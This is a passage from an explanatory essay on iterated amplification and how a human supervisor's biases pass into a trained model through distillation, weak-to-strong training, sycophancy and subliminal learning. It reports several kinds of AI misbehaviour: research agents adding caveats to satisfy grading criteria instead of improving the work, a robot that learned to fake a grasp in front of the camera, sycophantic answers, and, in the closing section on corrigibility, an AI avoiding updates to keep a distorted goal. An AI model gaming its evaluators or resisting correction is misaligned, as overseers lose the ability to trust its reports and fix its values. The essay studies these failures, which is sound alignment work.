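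Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing results. This would satisfy a criterion such as "the paper acknowledges its limitations", but it doesn't improve the research.

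Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers agreed with the graders' verdicts, and both papers broke the conference's technical rules. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan more tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

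Agents did much better in a study with measurable targets, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The agents looked for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents could propose training methods and data to improve the scores while keeping most of the model's general ability.

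The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to do well on particular tests. The agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. However, the researchers had only one attempt, of at most eight hours, to develop a method. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what agents can do with a score to work towards than of whether they have better judgement than people.

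The two studies differ in more than their targets, so comparing them can't show exactly how much a measurable target helps. But they fit the other results. Language models can divide work well when the parts are independent, when someone supplies the strategy, or when they can use a score to choose which attempts to keep. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had none of these advantages.

### Good results in use and a sound training signal

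The results for financial analysis and long inputs support the assumption that several copies of a model can do better than one, at least on those tasks. They don't show that the copies' combined answers are good enough to train a model on when nobody can check them, which iterated amplification also requires.

In Kim and colleagues' financial test, groups with a lead agent scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. A model that learned to give the groups' answers directly would do much better than the single agent, but would still get more than a third of the questions wrong. The researchers know this only because the test has an answer key. Without one, they couldn't tell which answers to leave out of the training data, or whether the next round had made the model better or worse.

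Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate 1,000 selected runs in which a much larger model had managed the division of work. The small model's scores on the four main tests improved by a median of 28%. This resembles training the human predictor H' in iterated amplification, except that the teacher was a model and not a person. The small model still makes the calls and doesn't learn to answer without them, so this isn't distillation. In a second experiment, they trained a model by reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could verify. Neither experiment tests what happens when the only training target is the combined answer and nobody knows whether it is right.

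In open-ended research, such an answer is dangerous because it looks right. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a way to align a new agent and wrongly believing you have found one. In the first case, people at least know they have failed. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment ended in a recognized failure because the graders knew the subject well enough to reject the papers. If a training process had used the same papers as examples of good research, the model would have learned to write more like them.

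## How a supervisor's bias enters a single amplification step

Iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, so X learns H's values and biases from the same decisions. Christiano and colleagues point out that with such a measure, an AI could search for the method that scored best, and no person would need to divide the question.

### Why a bias looks like a value

Suppose Design A costs $1 billion to build and $35 million a year to maintain, while Design B costs $1.3 billion to build and $15 million a year to maintain. Over thirty years, Design B's saving of $20 million a year is worth about $448 million today at a discount rate of 2%, which justifies the extra $300 million in building costs. At 6% the saving is worth only about $275 million, so Design A is better.

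Anna and Ben each take a turn as H, and both choose Design A. Anna discounts the future at 6% because she thinks the needs of today's residents are more urgent. Ben discounts it at 2%, but he underestimates maintenance costs, so he expects Design B to save only $10 million a year, which is worth $224 million to him.

Ben would switch to Design B if someone showed him the accounts of older transit lines, but Anna wouldn't. Checking whether better information would change a person's choice is a reasonable way to tell a mistake from a value. But the training data contain only the choices Anna and Ben made, so X learns to answer "Design A" from either of them.

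Anna and Ben would also differ on other questions. For example, Anna gives less weight to ticket income in the distant future, and Ben doesn't. An analyst with enough transcripts might work out which of them has a bias. But X's training only rewards it for matching H's answers, so X reproduces Ben's error more closely as it improves.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this difficulty in connection with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. To find out what people would want without their limitations, this method needs an accurate model of those limitations. Nobody can confirm such a model from behaviour alone, because people's true preferences are never directly visible. Iterated amplification uses H's decisions as they are, so it doesn't need the model, but it also keeps whatever is wrong with those decisions.

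### Asking, answering and weighing

Ben's bias can affect which subquestions he asks. Christiano and colleagues' division of the transit comparison includes maintenance, with separate estimates for each category of cost. Ben might leave maintenance out, or ask one question about it and a dozen about construction. Even perfect figures for tunnels and stations wouldn't expose the gap, because they don't include the cost of replacing track. X might bring up maintenance if Ben asked what similar projects had overlooked, but he would have to think to ask.

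The wording of a subquestion can also be biased. If Ben asks why maintenance on Design A will stay affordable, X can list true reasons why it will and leave out the reasons it might not. Confirmation bias includes this kind of one-sided search as well as one-sided interpretation of the results.

Ben may also get a leaf question wrong. He is asked whether $25 million a year is a realistic maintenance budget for Design A and says yes, but the true figure is $35 million. A leaf question has no subanswers to check his answer against. Even so, this is the easiest of his mistakes to find, because he has made a specific claim that can be checked against the accounts of one comparable line. Asking X may be less useful, since X may have learned its figure from Ben early in training. If so, several copies of X will answer $25 million, and Ben may take their agreement as confirmation.

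Finally, Ben may weigh the figures badly even when X reports them accurately. Construction is a single large bill that arrives soon, while maintenance is thirty smaller ones, and he may give the smaller bills too little weight. A more precise subanswer won't change this. The error is also hard to criticise, because H's values are supposed to affect the result at this point. Someone who reads the comparison can't tell whether Ben has made a mistake or shares Anna's priorities. Another subquestion might help, such as how often cities have regretted choosing the design that was cheaper to build, but Ben will ask it only if he already doubts his judgement.

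### What the human predictor learns

Most of X's training data come from the human predictor H', which may pick up a simpler rule than the one Ben follows.

Suppose Ben asks about maintenance only when a design uses an unfamiliar type of train, which happens in 40 out of 100 comparisons. H' could learn this rule, but "never ask about maintenance" is simpler and correctly predicts his behaviour 60% of the time. If H' learned nothing more precise and always made the most likely choice, it would never ask, and X would learn from a supervisor more biased than Ben. If H' chose at random, using its predicted probabilities, it would ask about as often as Ben does, but not necessarily when the train is unfamiliar.

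The same process that can make a regular bias worse can also remove occasional mistakes. If Ben normally asks about maintenance but forgets one time in ten because he is tired, an H' that makes the most likely choice will always ask.

Better subanswers may not help H' either. If an improved X starts adding maintenance warnings to its replies, H' may ignore them until Ben provides new transcripts, because it has no examples of how he reacts to such warnings.

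### People who answer questions with a model's help

In amplification, H works with replies from a model that is usually right. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

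A model's help can still make people more accurate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against the experts' answers.

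One task used exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU dataset). The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words (the QuALITY dataset), with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Participants could ask the model, a chat assistant, anything they liked.

| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
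| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model did about ten percentage points better than the model alone. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for scoring much higher than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which H wouldn't. This probably didn't teach them much, since their scores rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. They were also overconfident. When the group's vote gave an exam answer the highest possible confidence, 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

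Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, for example by restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest, more simply, that part of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

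As a rough calculation, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model on every question they can't answer, they will score 76% without judging any arguments. These scores are close to the results on the exam questions. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

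The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also can't explain the results on the stories, where conversation length wasn't significantly related to accuracy. Participants hadn't read the whole story, so they had less knowledge of their own to rely on. Many used the model to find quotations they could check in the text.

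### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered study, for which they published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Few participants had relevant expertise.

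For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research suggestions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The suggestions made no significant difference. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would have done at least as well as the average participant did after hours of research.

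The suggestions themselves were part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and even among those it had marked as high priority, only 55% were. Careful answers to unhelpful questions didn't reveal the mistake, just as they hadn't with Ben's subquestions about construction.

After their research, participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though they moved towards its wrong answers less than towards its right ones. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," after finding nothing to dispute a wrong answer.

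Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose you think an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that your research would expose three out of ten wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If you find nothing, you should raise your estimate to about 81%. Your confidence will therefore rise in the seven out of ten wrong answers you fail to expose, but fall to zero in the other three, so your average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to about 57%. A rise in this average suggests that participants overestimated how much their searches could reveal, or took support for a minor claim as support for the whole answer. With only 12 wrong answers, the material online may also have happened to be misleading.

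In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report results for ten more people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. These ten also got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is very small, but the wider spread suggests that GPT-4's answers led people to make the same mistakes. If so, a majority vote among supervisors who have all seen X's answer will correct fewer errors than a vote among people who haven't.

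Recchia and colleagues also tried two automatic methods that resemble parts of amplification. In one, models divided a question and its answer into facts that a web search could check, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the results. In the other, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two best participants, much as H' learns from H. Neither method did better than asking a model directly. Since 72 records is very little training data, the second result is better evidence that good judgement is hard to copy from a few examples than that it can't be copied at all.

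The main study tested only a simple protocol, with two-option questions and non-expert judges. Recchia and colleagues say their results may not apply to experts or to stronger protocols, such as debates over several rounds. But experts can show confirmation bias too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, lists experiments that found it in professional magistrates as well as jurors.

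People can also sometimes improve a more accurate model's judgements. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people and a model to check the facts in 1,918 sentences. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the cases where the model was least confident, and to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the model had found. However, people relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. This is relevant to amplification because X usually sends H a verdict. On a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements improved on AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items.

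### Leaving the weighing to the model

Christiano and colleagues expect X to eventually help weigh the subanswers, but a model can have similar biases. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of other AI agents' work. The judges had tools to inspect the results themselves, for example by running code or searching a database. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

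This note led the judge to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, an agent had to move 200 records to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent because of the expert's supposed opinion. For the two Claude models, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert in between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals. Better evidence wouldn't have prevented these reversals, because the judge already had the evidence it needed.

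Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the judges had no direct way of knowing the note was false. But they deferred even when they had conclusive evidence of their own. The Claude models changed correct verdicts more often in cases they had investigated for longer, perhaps because harder cases take more work and leave more room for doubt. The two other models changed correct verdicts less often in cases they had investigated for longer.

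Brown and colleagues also found that telling a judge the work contained a certain error influenced the judge far more than telling the judge to check for that error. So if Ben mentions in a subquestion that maintenance is a minor expense, he may change X's reply more than if he asks whether it is. His opinion may also influence X more than the note influenced the judges, because X's training rewards it for matching his answers.

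## What the trained model takes from a biased teacher

If distillation copied Ben's answers perfectly, X would also underestimate maintenance costs. But trained models are rarely perfect copies of their teachers, and they are sometimes more accurate. Whether X keeps one of H's mistakes depends largely on whether the mistake follows a pattern X can learn.

### Random errors and predictable errors

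Suppose X answers with a number, and training penalises the square of the difference between X's answer and H's. For a group of similar questions that X can't tell apart, the penalty is lowest when X gives the average of H's answers. With N such questions, this average is:

truth + systematic error + average of the N random errors

If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For example, if H's estimates of maintenance costs vary randomly by about 20%, the random part of the average over 400 similar questions shrinks to about 1%. If H's estimates are also 30% too low on average, X's will be too, and more examples will only make X match that low average more closely.

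When the answers are categories, X learns how often H gives each one and can choose the most common. Distillation then works like a majority vote over H's answers to many similar questions, so X can be more reliable than H where H is usually right, but less reliable where H is usually wrong.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random error a network can tolerate. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in 101 labels for each digit were right, and each of the nine wrong labels appeared about 10 times in 101. The best network still classified over 90% of new images correctly. It also tolerated random labels that favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the right label stayed slightly more common than any other.

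This tolerance requires more data. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network needed 2,000 correctly labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for errors spread evenly across the wrong labels. With K categories and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 90% for ten digits and 50% for yes-or-no questions.

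Biased human feedback could still do significant harm, because human errors often depend on the particular question, whereas the errors that Rolnick and colleagues introduced never depended on the individual image. Suppose the people who label the digits mistake every 1 with a long upstroke for a 7. These images might make up only 2% of the data, but on them the wrong label is always the most common one. The network can detect the long upstroke and will learn the mistake, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

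### When a student does better than its teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied students that are more capable than their teachers, using a small language model as the teacher in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the comparison model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the comparison model.

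Students almost always outperformed their teachers. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, GPT-4, the median recovery on 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the teacher. A student can outperform its teacher because it learned a great deal in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

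Students recovered much less of the gap, usually only about 10%, when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Of the tasks tested, this one is closest to judging open-ended answers, though Burns and colleagues suggest that the results may be weaker simply because the task is less familiar to pretrained models.

Students also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of image classifiers. When data are plentiful, the student corrects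 wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse.

Burns and colleagues tested which mistakes a student copies by keeping the teacher's accuracy the same and changing which answers were wrong. When the wrong labels were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly and hardly improved on the teacher. When all the errors were on the longest questions, the student learned to copy them especially quickly.

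### Why imperfect copying can help

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations researchers have proposed for why a student can outperform its teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it has absorbed all the errors. The paper studies a fourth case, in which the student has the same capacity as the teacher but too few examples to reproduce it exactly. Most of these explanations depend on something that prevents the student from copying the teacher completely, so a student that imitated the teacher better would lose its advantage.

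Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to improve on its teacher if it comes close to the teacher's average answer across the different ways the teacher could have turned out by chance. Averaging removes this variation, but if many people shared Ben's view of maintenance, the average of their estimates would still be too low.

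Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student. They split the teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student's average squared error is then:

A + the average squared size of the teacher's error that the student can represent

Here, A is the error that would remain after training on perfect answers. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the teachers' largest errors.

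Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, although Li and Cai's formula might suggest that more capable students always inherit more errors because they can represent more. The formula applies to students that combine the labels linearly, whereas Burns and colleagues used pretrained networks with limited further training. A large model may be able to represent a small model's mistakes, but those mistakes may still be harder to learn than the correct answers.

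Li and Cai also prove that someone who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether the student has improved. They describe two situations with different correct answers. Each teacher and student gives the same answers in both, but the first teacher's student is more accurate than its teacher in one situation and less accurate in the other. Knowing some of the correct answers would show which situation is the real one, but an open-ended task may not have any.

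A student may also fail to make up for what its teacher leaves out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds in a mathematical analysis that a student can filter out much of its teacher's random variation, but any part of the truth that the teacher can't represent limits what the student learns. The student may even discard useful information to match the teacher. Similarly, X may know from pretraining that track wears out, but still learn to compare transit systems without considering maintenance because Ben's answers never depend on it.

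Misleading patterns cause a further problem when they are more common in some data than in others. A weak model that has seen few cows in deserts may take a sandy background as evidence of a camel. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this case mathematically and test it on several image datasets. In their model, a student with enough data improves on its teacher if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labels. If the proportions differ, the improvement shrinks and can disappear, even with unlimited data. This could affect amplification if Ben's experience is with conventional trains but many of the training questions are about unfamiliar ones.

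### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

X could learn to give correct answers or to predict what H would answer. If H is right on 90% of the training questions, giving correct answers matches 90% of the training data, while predicting H matches all of it. Training therefore favours predicting H, as far as X can.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Their students were not specifically trained to imitate small language models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text. To test an extreme case, the researchers added the teacher's opinion to every question in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", then asked for the student's own view. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the reward for confidence it fell from about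 80% to 5%.

When a model learns its teacher's bias, the result resembles sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five AI assistants regularly adjusted their answers to the user's views. They also found in human preference data that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it agreed with the user. People, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Training on such preferences rewards a wrong answer whenever the person judging prefers it.

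A system can exploit people's errors without understanding them. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged short videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball. The judges made the same mistake each time because they always saw the scene from the same angle.

In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, X learns from H's answers rather than from ratings, which removes one cause of sycophancy. But the wording of a question can still reveal what H expects. If Ben tends to ask why maintenance will stay affordable, and his own answers to such questions accept the premise, X will learn to accept it too. X can also learn what H likes in versions of the method where H picks the best of several replies.

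Further training can reduce sycophancy when a benchmark measures it, as in the Anthropic Fellows Program's study. But no sycophancy benchmark would have shown that Ben's questions about maintenance were leading.

### Biases from pretraining

X can have biases before H gives it any answers. Language models show many cognitive biases known from psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) studied these biases in finetuned models, which had been trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. It left open whether the biases came from pretraining or finetuning.

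In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, they asked each model what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. A model showed the bias if it gave a higher figure in the second version.

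Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias patterns than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining rather than finetuning. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Both groupings were weak, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral finetuned by other people.

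Finetuning still affected how strongly the biases appeared. For example, the believability of a conclusion hardly affected T5's judgement of valid arguments before finetuning (a score of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the score rose to 0.50 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates hidden tendencies, which finetuning brings out or adjusts. However, their two main models also have different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference between them.

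The experiment also didn't test a teacher who makes the same mistake throughout the training data. Ordinary instruction datasets cover many tasks and come from many sources, while in amplification all the answers could depend on one person's judgement. The results show that X might keep some of its biases after a careful H replaces a biased one, but not that X would avoid learning Ben's biases.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

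A model can also pass on a trait through answers unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any response containing anything but numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

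This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. When the student learns to produce similar numbers, its activations shift in much the same direction, and this also gives it a preference for cats. A student that starts from another model represents the concept differently, so learning the same numbers has a different effect.

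Amplification would often meet the requirement of a shared starting model, because X learns from answers that earlier copies of X helped to produce. A trait of X could therefore persist from one round to the next even if H read every answer and found nothing wrong. H's own biases can't reach X this way, since a person shares no network weights with X. But H' is also a network, and could pass traits to X if both started from the same model.

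So far the effect seems fragile in the open models examined most closely. Both groups found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained the entire model. Nief and colleagues also varied the rank, which controls how many weights LoRA adds. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training. After training on numbers from a teacher biased toward wolves, the share rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512.

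The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Among students trained with a prompt calling them ChatGPT, the highest rate of mentioning wolves under that same prompt was 97.9% of responses. That student's rate fell to 13.0% with an empty prompt.

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they finetuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The effect may be stronger if the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next words, which contain more information than the text alone. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a small model acquired a preference for bears this way. Removing 43 animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The 2018 version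 of amplification trains X on finished answers, which would leave out most of the information in the teacher's probabilities.

### Bias over several rounds

In amplification, X's answers help to produce the next training answers, so a bias that survives one round can influence later ones. A simple model illustrates this. Let b(t) be the percentage by which X underestimates maintenance costs after t rounds. In each round H adds a new bias c, and a share g of the bias in X's subanswers carries over:

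b(t + 1) = c + g·b(t)

The table shows what happens if c is 2 and X starts without bias. The values are illustrative and don't come from measurements.

| Share carried over (g) | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | Settles at 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 13.0% | Settles at 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 20% | Grows by 2 points each round |
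| 1.2 | 2% | 7.3% | 14.9% | 51.9% | Grows faster each round |

If g is below 1, the bias settles at c/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing, at least for a while. The underestimate in the last row would pass 100% in round 14, which is impossible, so g would have to fall eventually.

How H combines the subanswers affects g. If only one of four equal cost items is 10% too low, the total is 2.5% too low, so H passes on a quarter of the bias. If every item is 10% too low, so is the total, and H passes on all of it. Multiplying can increase the bias. If H multiplies the number of repairs by the price of each, and both figures are 10% too low, the result is 19% too low. H can reduce g by checking subanswers against real accounts, but will increase it by treating subanswers that share an error as independent confirmation.

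Distillation also affects how much bias accumulates. Suppose recombination multiplies the existing bias by 1.2 and H adds another 2 percentage points. If X copies the result exactly, the bias grows as in the last row. If X learns only half of any systematic error, c falls to 1 and g to 0.6, so the bias settles at 2.5%. It therefore matters whether weak-to-strong results also apply to human errors. A human predictor that exaggerates H's habits would instead increase both c and g.

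Many training rounds don't necessarily produce a large bias. In permutation powering, X's answers about squares and cubes depend only on look-ups, so those answers stop changing once X has learned them. Likewise, a question with a six-level tree can accumulate bias at each level, but further training doesn't add more. The rounds in the table therefore correspond most closely to levels of the tree. Open-ended questions may have no fixed number of levels, because H can ask subquestions that are as hard as the original.

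Training models in a chain, each by the one before it, has sometimes improved the results. Burns and colleagues had a small model train a slightly larger one, which then trained the next, and so on up to the largest. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the smallest model train the largest directly. It helped little on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

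*Trust Functions* (2026) reports gains that build up from one student to the next when a second network reads the teacher's internal activations and filters out labels that are probably wrong. A person has no activations for it to read, and those of H' may show only how confidently it predicts H's answer, which is weak evidence of whether H is right.

None of these experiments measured human bias over real rounds of amplification. In the 2018 experiment, H was an algorithm with exact rules, and the weak-to-strong chains used models as teachers. Recchia and colleagues studied people, but did not train a model on their answers and then have those people use it. We therefore have no measured values of c or g for the illustration.

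### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists have studied a related process called iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous learner's output, as when a language passes from parents to children. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish modelled a chain of learners who share a prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible rule before seeing any examples. Each learner sees some examples, updates these probabilities, picks a rule at random in proportion to them, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Over time, the chance that a learner holds a particular rule approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

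Suppose rule A is to consider maintenance costs and rule B is to ignore them. All learners give A a prior probability of 20%, but the first teacher follows A. Each teacher passes on a single example, which has a 90% chance of pointing to the teacher's own rule. The next learner adopts A with a probability of about 63%. After three handovers this has fallen to 32%, and after ten to 20%, the same as the prior. The probability p of following A changes at each handover like this:

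p(t + 1) = 0.094 + 0.532·p(t)

This has the same form as the bias model, with g at about 0.53. If each teacher passed on more examples, g would be closer to 1 and the drift would be slower, but it would end in the same place. Once learners hold rules in the prior's proportions, those proportions stay the same on average, because the learners produce the mix of examples that the next learner already expects.

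The chain can exaggerate the prior if each learner instead adopts the most probable rule. Suppose B has a prior probability of 95%. Even after an example that points to A, the probability of A is only about 32%, so the learner adopts B. After one handover, every learner follows B, although its prior probability was only 95%.

Amplification differs from these chains because H takes part in every round. The first teacher's influence fades in iterated learning, while H keeps supplying new decisions that can pull X away from its prior. Those decisions could correct biases from pretraining that H doesn't share, but not biases that H and X have in common, such as a tendency to neglect maintenance if both have it.

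Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to language models that learn from each other's output. Their experiments with several models supported its predictions, including that slight biases can grow from one generation to the next. They also argue that selecting which outputs the next model learns from can guide this process in a better direction. In amplification, H or a model trained to predict H would have to make that selection.

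## Whether more deliberation would correct the human's biases

With enough help, Ben could find the accounts of older transit lines himself and correct his bias toward underestimating maintenance costs. He could ask one copy of X what people usually overlook when they compare transit systems, ask another to make the case for Design B, and have a third look up what cities have spent on replacing track. Anna could ask the same questions and still prefer Design A, because she gives less weight to the distant future and deliberation would not change that value.

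The hope behind HCH, the unlimited tree of humans that amplification approximates, is that more deliberation would correct a person's biases. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in 2016, Christiano (2018) called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". He was hopeful mainly about a person who is already prudent and wise. He also noted that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

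A commenter objected that the definition of HCH may have several solutions, some of them strange. Suppose Ben answers the question "Am I wrong about maintenance?" by asking the machine and repeating its reply. The definition is then satisfied whether the machine always answers yes or always answers no. Training removes the ambiguity because it starts from a particular model, but Ben then gets whatever answer that model happened to give first. The tree can correct him only if somebody in it looks at the accounts instead of asking for another opinion.

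It is also uncertain how much people achieve by checking their own judgments, since someone who considers maintenance trivial is unlikely to check their views on it. In Recchia and colleagues' study, doing research made people more confident even when their answers were wrong. This is stronger evidence against quick review by non-experts than against the long, organised deliberation that Christiano has in mind.

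### Accepting correction

Christiano wants X to be corrigible and doesn't expect it to start with exactly the right values. *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word for a system that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes and make better decisions, while keeping them informed and in control. Earlier writers mostly used the word for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off switch.

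*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains that an AI usually achieves a goal better if it keeps pursuing it, so an AI that has only partly learned the intended goal often has a reason to avoid further updates. An X that pursued a distorted version of Ben's values would try to preserve the distortion. Christiano expects a corrigible X to help correct it, because even with a poor model of Ben, X can predict that he would like the model to improve and doesn't want to be deceived. Small errors would then shrink over time. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

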